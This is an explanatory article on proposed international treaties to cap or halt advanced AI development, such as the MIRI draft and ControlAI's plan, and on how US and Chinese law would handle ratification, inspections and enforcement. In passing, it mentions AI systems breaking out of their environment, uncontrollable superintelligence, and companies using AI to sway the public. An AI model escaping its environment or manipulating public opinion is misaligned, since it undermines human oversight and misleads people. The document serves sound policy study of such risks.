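# International treaties on advanced AI and the political systems of the states that would sign them

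## What an agreement on advanced AI would ask of a state, and how a state becomes bound

A restrictive agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an international agreement that caps, licenses or halts the development of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. No such agreement exists as of October 2026, and the US-China talks of that year have not produced one. Research institutes and campaign groups have been writing drafts since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and identifies where they agree and differ.

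Most of the drafters want to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to control it. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) They worry because of how developers make current systems. An automated training process adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those settings why it made a given choice or what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built this way could plausibly cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt. Specialists disagree about the probability. In a 2023 survey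 the paper cites, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most gave a lower one.

Whether states governed as differently as the United States and China could sign and keep an agreement on advanced AI depends partly on the law of treaties, which determines when a treaty becomes binding, and partly on what the agreement would require of each state's institutions.

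### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how a state becomes bound by a treaty. China is a party to it. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. American governments have still treated much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

A state that helps negotiate a treaty has no duty to join it. By signing, a state formally indicates that it intends to join. In large arms-control treaties, signing usually does not yet bind the state to the terms, although negotiators may agree that signature alone is enough. Otherwise, the state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty after whatever approval its own law requires. A state that missed the signing can normally accede later with the same effect. The treaty's terms bind no state until it enters into force, and its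 entry-into-force condition specifies which states, or how many, must ratify first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, needs ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

A state bound by a treaty is called a party, and any other state is a non-party. A state that stays out of an agreement others have joined or are ready to join is commonly called a holdout. Most arms-control treaties let parties withdraw after a notice period, and the best-known draft AI treaty sets that period at twelve months.

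Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signing a treaty subject to ratification obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States did in 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court. Lawyers generally take the duty to cover only acts that would make the treaty pointless, which are far fewer than the acts the treaty itself would forbid.

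A signatory to a cap on AI would probably not breach Article 18 if its companies kept training models at their usual scale while its legislature debated. It might well breach the article if it used that time to scatter computer chips across secret sites so that inspectors could never count them. Completing a superintelligence would defeat the treaty outright, since the treaty's whole purpose is to prevent that single event. The gap between signature and entry into force is therefore more dangerous here than in most arms control, where a few extra missiles built during the wait can be scrapped later.

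### The MIRI draft of November 2025

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in California. Its technical governance team published a fifteen-article agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed it for lay readers in May 2026. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that test in time, so the agreement presumes that any unauthorised development exceeding its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and in practice a state's compliance would be judged against those numerical limits.

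The main limit is a compute threshold, which caps the total arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but before training, engineers can estimate the number of operations and nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. Their Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require a prior report and permission, and smaller runs require neither. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because the parameters of many large models are public and no government can recall them.

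Companies already train models above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. Owners could keep running such models but could not train new ones on that scale. The drafters cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. Other proposals set much higher thresholds. A brief for American policymakers by ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example with a ceiling of 10^27. A government whose companies train at 10^26 could sign Aguirre's version without stopping them, but would have to shut their training down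 under the MIRI version.

The second number concerns hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, specialised AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no private owners. Training time equals the number of operations required divided by the chips' combined useful speed. The drafters assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 operations in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach that level in under three hours. Someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore reach the supervised range, but reaching the banned range would be impractically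 slow.

Research into better training methods weakens limits based on the number of training operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below even the reporting threshold. A single invention can speed up this decline. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The drafters therefore restrict research as well as training, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

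Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the permanent staff that runs the monitoring. In an emergency, the Technical Body's director can tighten thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, and no other state votes on them, so a third country that ratified would accept in advance whatever Washington and Beijing later added. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the same training limits but creates an international agency under a council of fifteen states. That council decides most questions by majority, so China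 or the United States could be outvoted, which the MIRI draft does not allow.

Verification, the means by which parties check that others comply, takes up more of the text than any other subject. It depends on the fact that few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print those. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find all its clusters above the limit, move them into declared sites and hand over a register, then update it every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would check that the chips run existing models and do not train new ones. Intelligence services would look for hidden sites by satellite and other means. The drafters expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably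 easy too. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

Two provisions look weaker than their wording suggests. The 120-day deadline covers every cluster above 16 chips, but the drafters' timetable has governments registering clusters of 100 chips only by day 100 and those of 16 in the second year, so a government acting in good faith could miss the deadline. The second provision is for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The host state must open the site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus, and nothing in the article bars the suspected state from voting. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless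 three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the requesting and inspected states do not vote. Scher and colleagues provide a partial remedy, since both powers keep their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the Technical Body learns.

The draft also has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. That is workable with two negotiating states, but if there were fifty, any one of them could keep the treaty from entering into force.

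The drafters acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and they list its drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, an end to the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. MIRI argues that a crisis or a shift in opinion has often created political will suddenly. It also outlines a slower path, in which the two powers begin with a joint pledge against AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

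### ControlAI's plan and its forerunner

In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that assumes AI poses a risk of extinction and proposes a response meant to hold for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI nobody can control. In Phase 1, they build international institutions strong enough to withstand rogue projects and rivalry between states. Phase 2 covers the science of powerful AI that stays under human control. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by independent national agencies, corporate oversight and a treaty. It calls the plan's logic clear-headed but says the plan mostly leaves aside the messier problems of political enforcement and incentives.

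The moratorium has four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, none may be able to break out of the environment it runs in, none may operate without known bounds, and general intelligence must stay below the superhuman level. As soon as the plan appeared, readers objected that the first condition was either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. One reader then pointed out that nearly every useful AI product, including ChatGPT, comes from mathematical optimisation. How a state defines "found systems" in law would determine whether its regulator supervises a handful of laboratories or most of the software industry's newest products.

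ControlAI would give the daily work to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". A regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, and have a team dismissed and its members prosecuted. In its brief for American policymakers, ControlAI describes a three-tier licensing system that begins with a training licence. In a companion brief written for any country, it proposes building the regulators out of the AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments founded to study and test advanced models. The institutes would gain authority to enforce rules on developers above set levels of computing power and general ability.

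*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is a forerunner of both the plan and the MIRI draft. Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development when many people were calling for international rules but few had tried to write any. They borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti again called for a treaty in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

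The MIRI draft and ControlAI's plan rely on different overseers, and a state's political system may let it accept one arrangement but not the other. The MIRI draft relies on rival states watching each other. A training run in the supervised range could begin only if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approved it in writing. ControlAI's plan relies first on a domestic agency that can say no to companies its own government favours.

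### Five demands on a state

Taken together, the texts make five demands.

A party must stop the projects that the agreement forbids, whoever runs them. Stopping private companies' projects requires a statute, passed by the legislature or whatever body makes law in its place. Stopping military and intelligence programmes requires an order from the head of government or the supreme command, and some way for outsiders to know that the order is being obeyed. The MIRI draft permits lighter physical access at sensitive state facilities and acknowledges that other parties may think this unfair. Governments need not take ownership of the chips. Large data centres may stay where they are under private ownership, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

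A party must also admit inspectors, which requires action by the executive, above all the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the security services. If a company owns the site, a statute or a court must give foreign inspectors a right of entry. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Developers of mid-sized models would have to hand over all their training code and show the staff of the Technical Body all their training data under supervision. The whistleblower rules may be even harder to accept. Each party must let its citizens, including officials, report violations to an international body, must protect them from prosecution for doing so, and must offer asylum to people who have informed on another party.

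Restricting research reaches further into society. The MIRI draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. It does not cover work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. A party may not let anyone fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited class. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and keep track of, though attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000. The legislature would have to create the offences, and ministries, funding bodies and universities would apply the rules day by day. Where judges can strike down a law, the courts would decide whether to uphold a ban on publishing mathematics.

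The fourth demand is a competent regulator. This is central to ControlAI's plan, but the MIRI draft also requires one, because Article IX obliges each party to create or empower a domestic agency that knows the researchers, explains the limits to them and imposes penalties. The state organ that matters here is the agency itself, which needs staff who understand how companies train models, a budget that a hostile minister cannot cut off, and enough independence from whichever department is responsible for helping the national AI industry succeed.

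Finally, parties must put pressure on states that stay outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without wider enforcement, the next developer would catch up within perhaps two years. Under their draft, parties would therefore deny chips to non-parties and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force. This work would fall to the trade ministry and its export-control office, the finance ministry for sanctions, diplomats and, if force were used, the armed forces.

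## Checking a draft against the United States' political system

Only the president can negotiate and ratify an international agreement for the United States, though Congress can press him to do so. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. A president who wanted an agreement would still face the other hurdles, which are high enough that he could fail.

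### The choice of legal form

An American president can make a binding commitment in three ways. A treaty under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which authorizes the president to ratify the treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). Senators can attach conditions to the resolution. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which needs a majority in each house and the president's signature. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, and Congress does not vote on it.

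All three create equal obligations under international law, as Brookings (2020) notes, but their domestic effects differ. An agreement backed by a statute can carry criminal penalties, a budget and rights of entry. A sole executive agreement can rely only on the president's existing authority over the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and diplomacy, and on any powers that existing statutes give him. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. By the same reasoning, a president could halt the Pentagon's training runs on his own authority but would need a statute to halt a company's. His successor could also cancel a sole executive agreement immediately, whereas a statute remains in force until Congress repeals it.

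Treaties have become a small share of the international agreements the United States makes. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the federal government made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties were under 6% of the total. Most of the executive agreements had some basis in statute. In one count for 1946 to 1972, 88% of all agreements were executive agreements with at least some statutory basis, 6% were treaties and a little over 5% were sole executive agreements.

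Arms control is an exception, since presidents have generally sent arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. But in 1972 both houses approved the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers by joint resolution, and a 1961 statute on arms limits expressly allows either route. The Senate has since insisted that militarily significant limits go through it as treaties. In *Treaties' End* (2008), Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued for using congressional-executive agreements far more widely. Courts have never settled whether these agreements and treaties are interchangeable. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) attributes this partly to courts dismissing the challenges as political questions or for lack of standing, meaning that the person suing had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue.

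A president can make a non-binding political commitment without Congress's approval, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Such a commitment would be hard to keep secret. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, and a 2022 amendment extended that requirement to important non-binding ones.

### Counting senators

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, and the Republicans split 29 to 26. The convention had unusual advantages. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had signed it, and the chemical manufacturers' association lobbied for it because companies in states that did not join would lose export sales.

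The Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26 in December 2010. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. Thirteen Republicans supported it, after Obama promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans in favour. This was 18 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that monitors could not detect the smallest explosions and that the United States might need tests to keep its warheads reliable. An AI treaty would face a similar objection about detection, because even the MIRI drafters expect small clusters of chips to be hard to find.

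The Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the elections of November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. If every Democrat in the new Senate supported an AI treaty and all 100 senators voted, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans. That is a smaller number than voted for New START, but Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party or wait for him to change his mind. (A negotiator can also cite such numbers abroad to win concessions.)

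The congressional-executive route needs fewer senators. A minority can block a bill by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, and ending one normally takes 60 votes, so four Republicans would be enough if the House agreed. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this route in 1993 and passed the Senate by 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds it would have needed as a treaty.

### Turning the agreement into American law

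Even a ratified treaty may change nothing inside the United States. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a Mexican citizen on death row whom Texas police had never told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must reconsider his case, and President George W. Bush had instructed the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the instruction bound Texas, which executed the prisoner a few months later. The treaties did not make the ruling directly enforceable in American courts, and Congress had passed no statute that did.

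Most of a restrictive agreement would need an implementing statute, because American courts do not treat a treaty as a source of criminal offences and a treaty cannot appropriate money. Article IX of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website accounts for this by obliging each party to pass whatever laws it needs to punish prohibited research. Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce clearly covers the sale and use of data-centre chips.

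The Article II route therefore requires the Senate to consent to the treaty and both houses to pass the statute. After the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took eighteen months to pass the implementing act, and international inspectors first visited a commercial American plant only in 2000. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for registering chips. A congressional-executive agreement could avoid most of the delay by putting approval and the domestic rules in one bill.

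American courts might not enforce later changes to the agreement, such as tighter training limits imposed by the MIRI draft's governing bodies. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington considered similar decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and refused to treat them as law enforceable in American courts because Congress had not enacted them. An AI statute would have to direct an American regulator to copy each new limit into its own rules, which companies could challenge in court.

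### Banning research

The Bill of Rights limits what an agreement can do, whatever legal form the president chooses for it. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override the right to trial by jury, and lawyers cite the case for the general rule that a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids.

The MIRI draft would stop people from funding, teaching or publishing research on better training methods. The First Amendment protects speech, and American judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, which forbids a publication before it appears. In the 1990s the government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that source code was protected speech and that the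 licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but added that judges must also consider what the code can do when a computer runs it. The Supreme Court has ruled on neither case.

Supporters of a ban can also cite precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, but courts have hardly tested those restrictions. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, and the government dropped the case six months later when others published similar material. Nuclear weapons research also took place mostly in government laboratories, among people who had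 agreed to secrecy as a condition of their clearance, whereas much AI research takes place in companies and universities whose staff have made no such agreement.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is a better precedent for the MIRI draft. The Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, such as petitioning the United Nations, and it deferred to the government's judgement about national security. A court that accepted the evidence on superintelligence might defer similarly. But the law in *Holder* left people free to speak independently of the banned groups, while the MIRI draft would stop a professor with no connection to any forbidden project from publishing a paper on efficient AI training.

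Congress would be on firmer legal ground regulating experiments than regulating papers. Running a training method on a large cluster is conduct, and the government routinely regulates dangerous conduct. It can also refuse to fund a line of work, as it did from 2014 to 2017 with some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Neither measure would stop a theorist from working out a better method and posting it online, so the training limits would still become less effective over time.

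### Admitting inspectors to private sites

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. The Court exempts closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A drafter should assume that the exemption does not cover data centres.

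Congress has solved much of this problem for chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. For a routine inspection, the government then applies to a magistrate judge for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, it must obtain a criminal search warrant by showing probable cause that a violation has occurred. One of the Senate's conditions for approving the convention also forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories.

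The act lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The convention gives parties no such right, and arms-control specialists have criticised the clause because other states could copy it. Nobody knows how much harm the clause would do, because no state has requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

Congress would probably demand the same clause in an AI statute. The clause would weaken the MIRI draft less than it first appears to, because the United States could already block a challenge inspection under that draft. Getting a warrant is a bigger obstacle. The draft allows 24 hours to open a suspected site. A judge can issue a warrant in that time, but the evidence might be a tip from Chinese intelligence that an American court could not check.

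Permanent inspectors are easier to accommodate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union stationed inspectors from 1988 at the gates of a privately owned rocket plant in Utah. The plant depended on government contracts, so its consent was easy to obtain. Congress could obtain similar consent from AI companies by making inspectors' access a condition of a licence to run large clusters.

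Inspecting people is harder than inspecting buildings. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment and whereabouts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before police could obtain a week of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Researchers could also decline to answer questions that might incriminate them. The MIRI draft would protect officials who report violations to an international body, which would require changes to the laws on classified information.

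### Paying for idle data centres

At the price Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion. Their owners would sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

Data centre owners would probably lose a claim for compensation if they kept the chips and could still run existing models on them. During the Second World War the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful work. The mine owners sought compensation, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused it because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In a modern case judges would also weigh the owner's loss and the return the owner could reasonably have expected. An owner who still earns money from today's models has lost future profits, which courts compensate far less readily than the loss of property.

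Owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials removed the hardware. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the government must pay farmers for raisins it takes under a programme to support prices. The MIRI draft would require owners of small clusters to move their chips to monitored sites, which comes closer to a physical taking, though the owners could still use the chips remotely. Trade secrets count as property too, so a company could seek payment if an inspector leaked its training code. Under the chemical weapons act, owners can bring such claims against the United States when international inspectors take their property. Congress may also choose to pay more than the Constitution requires in order to win votes.

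### The regulator and the states outside

Congress can create an AI regulator, but it may not be able to give that regulator the independence ControlAI wants. A president who wanted to win an AI race could then replace the officials whose job was to stop it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful consumer agency from dismissal by the president. Multi-member commissions long had more protection, but in 2025 the Court let Trump dismiss members of several while they challenged their dismissals in court.

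Pressuring states outside the agreement would require the least new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict chip exports, as it has done to China since October 2022, and older laws allow sanctions. But current controls are aimed at China, which would be the main partner in the agreement. The government would have to redirect them at non-parties while many in Congress want tighter controls on China. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Congress may restrict AI chip exports further before the new members take office. The president's authority to use military force is legally contested. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them, but presidents have often ordered short strikes without seeking its approval.

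### How long an American promise lasts

Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote. His administration relied on existing law and on an earlier climate convention that the Senate had approved, and the American emissions pledge was probably non-binding, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement did not allow notice of withdrawal during its first three years, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined on his first day in office. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

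Senate consent would not have prevented this. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, all of which the Senate had approved. When senators challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who holds the power to end treaties. Lawyers also dispute whether a president may leave a trade agreement that Congress approved, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) describes. Congress has tried to restrict withdrawal from one treaty. Since 2023 a statute has forbidden the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

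China would have to plan for a president who takes office in January 2029 and gives notice of withdrawal that day. The MIRI draft lets a state leave twelve months after giving notice, so the United States would be free of the treaty in January 2030. By the drafters' own figures, a large data centre could then pass the banned level of training within hours. An implementing statute would last longer, so it may be worth more to a foreign government than ratification. Repeal needs both houses of Congress, and 41 senators can block it. A ban written into American law without reference to the treaty would therefore still bind companies after the treaty lapsed. A hostile administration could enforce the ban weakly, but it could not make large training runs lawful on its own.

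### Congress, companies and voters in 2026

The bill closest to the drafts is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Both versions were still in committee after the November elections. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the department has written safety rules, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that developers of advanced AI could operate only under a federal charter, and that regulators could inspect their models and premises and question their employees. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

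Passing the bill would not bring the United States into compliance with the MIRI draft, because the bill's threshold is ten times higher than the draft's. But the bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader. According to the summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies would argue about whether existing models already qualify. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the summary includes no provision for foreign inspectors.

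Support for an agreement with China is narrower than the interest in regulation. In a letter, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate with President Xi Jinping, proposed common testing rules, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). All 17 were Democrats, and a treaty needs up to 67 votes. By contrast, a November 2025 resolution affirms the importance of American dominance in AI. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, which would also handle an AI treaty.

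Voters are more favourable. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined AI with data centres, and Landes notes that local campaigns against data centres mostly concerned electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. None of these figures measures support for letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

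Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they have against existing attempts at regulation, and he warns that they may use their own systems to sway the public. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. The industry is divided, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, although that willingness has not yet been tested by a vote on a specific limit. Chemical manufacturers supported the 1997 convention partly because it banned weapons they did not sell, whereas a cap on training would restrict the AI companies' main product.

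A president who opposes an AI bill can veto it, and Congress then needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Wiblin thinks a strong bill would struggle to get those votes at current levels of concern. He expects more from measures that both parties support, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. These would also give a later regulator information it would need to enforce an agreement.

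### Verdict on the five demands

| Demand | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Stop forbidden projects | Compatible with a statute | The president can halt military projects by order, but only Congress can authorise a general ban on private ones. |
| Admit inspectors | Compatible with a statute | Owners must consent or a judge must issue a warrant, and Congress would probably let the president refuse visits. |
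| Restrict research | In conflict as drafted | A ban on publishing and teaching would probably fail in court; a ban on large experiments could survive. |
| Create a competent regulator | Compatible with a statute | Congress can supply powers and money, but protection from a hostile president is doubtful. |
| Put pressure on states outside | Compatible | Existing law covers export controls and sanctions; prolonged use of force needs Congress. |

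## Checking a draft against China's political system

In China the leaders of the Communist Party would decide whether to join an agreement on AI, and no court, legislature or company could overrule them, whereas in the United States 34 senators can block a treaty. The harder problems for a drafter come after the leaders agree, because ministries, provinces and companies must then carry out the decision, and foreigners must be able to check that they have.

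### Who decides and who ratifies

China is a party-state, where one ruling party directs the government, the courts and the regulators. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and serves as president, a largely ceremonial office. The State Council, led by the premier, is the cabinet. The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets for about a week each year, so its Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws and approves treaties.

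Under the NPC Standing Committee's 1990 statute on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, the foreign ministry prepares a Chinese draft, often with another ministry that knows the subject, and the State Council approves it. If negotiators later agree to major changes, the State Council must approve the text again. After signature, the State Council refers the treaty to the Standing Committee, and the president ratifies it once the committee has voted in favour. The committee must vote on political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any treaty whose negotiators agreed to require ratification. A cap on AI training would almost certainly need such a vote. Lesser agreements need only the approval of the State Council or a ministry, so China could probably accept a modest first step, such as advance notice of large training runs, without a vote in the legislature.

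The 1990 statute does not mention the Party, but regulations in force since January 2023 require ministries to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). The Central Committee has about 200 full members and seldom meets, so in practice Xi and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leaders, would decide.

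The legislature votes after that. It has occasionally resisted the government. In 1999 a bill to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short in the NPC Standing Committee, which passed it six months later. But the committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits it to the Party's leadership at every stage of lawmaking. Global Times (2025) reported that at one session in October 2025 the committee ratified treaties on criminal justice with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, revised the Cybersecurity Law and removed General He Weidong from the Central Military Commission. The Party had expelled him earlier that month.

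China's leaders can easily ratify a treaty when they want to, but they do not always want to. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and still has not ratified it. An American president may seek ratification and fail to get it, whereas a treaty stays unratified in China because the leadership has chosen not to ratify it.

China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against statutes, so ministries would need a law or State Council regulations to enforce an AI agreement at home. China can have these ready before it ratifies the agreement. The State Council issued its rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, sixteen months before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the US Congress passed its legislation only after the Senate voted on the convention.

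### Regulators without independence

In 2025 an entrant in a policy sprint run by Apart Research, an AI safety research group, examined how well ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* fits China's political system. The author argues that the plan assumes independent regulators, cooperative local governments, companies that police themselves and a national government with stable interests, and that none of these assumptions is safe in a party-state. The author still thinks an agreement with China is possible, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle.

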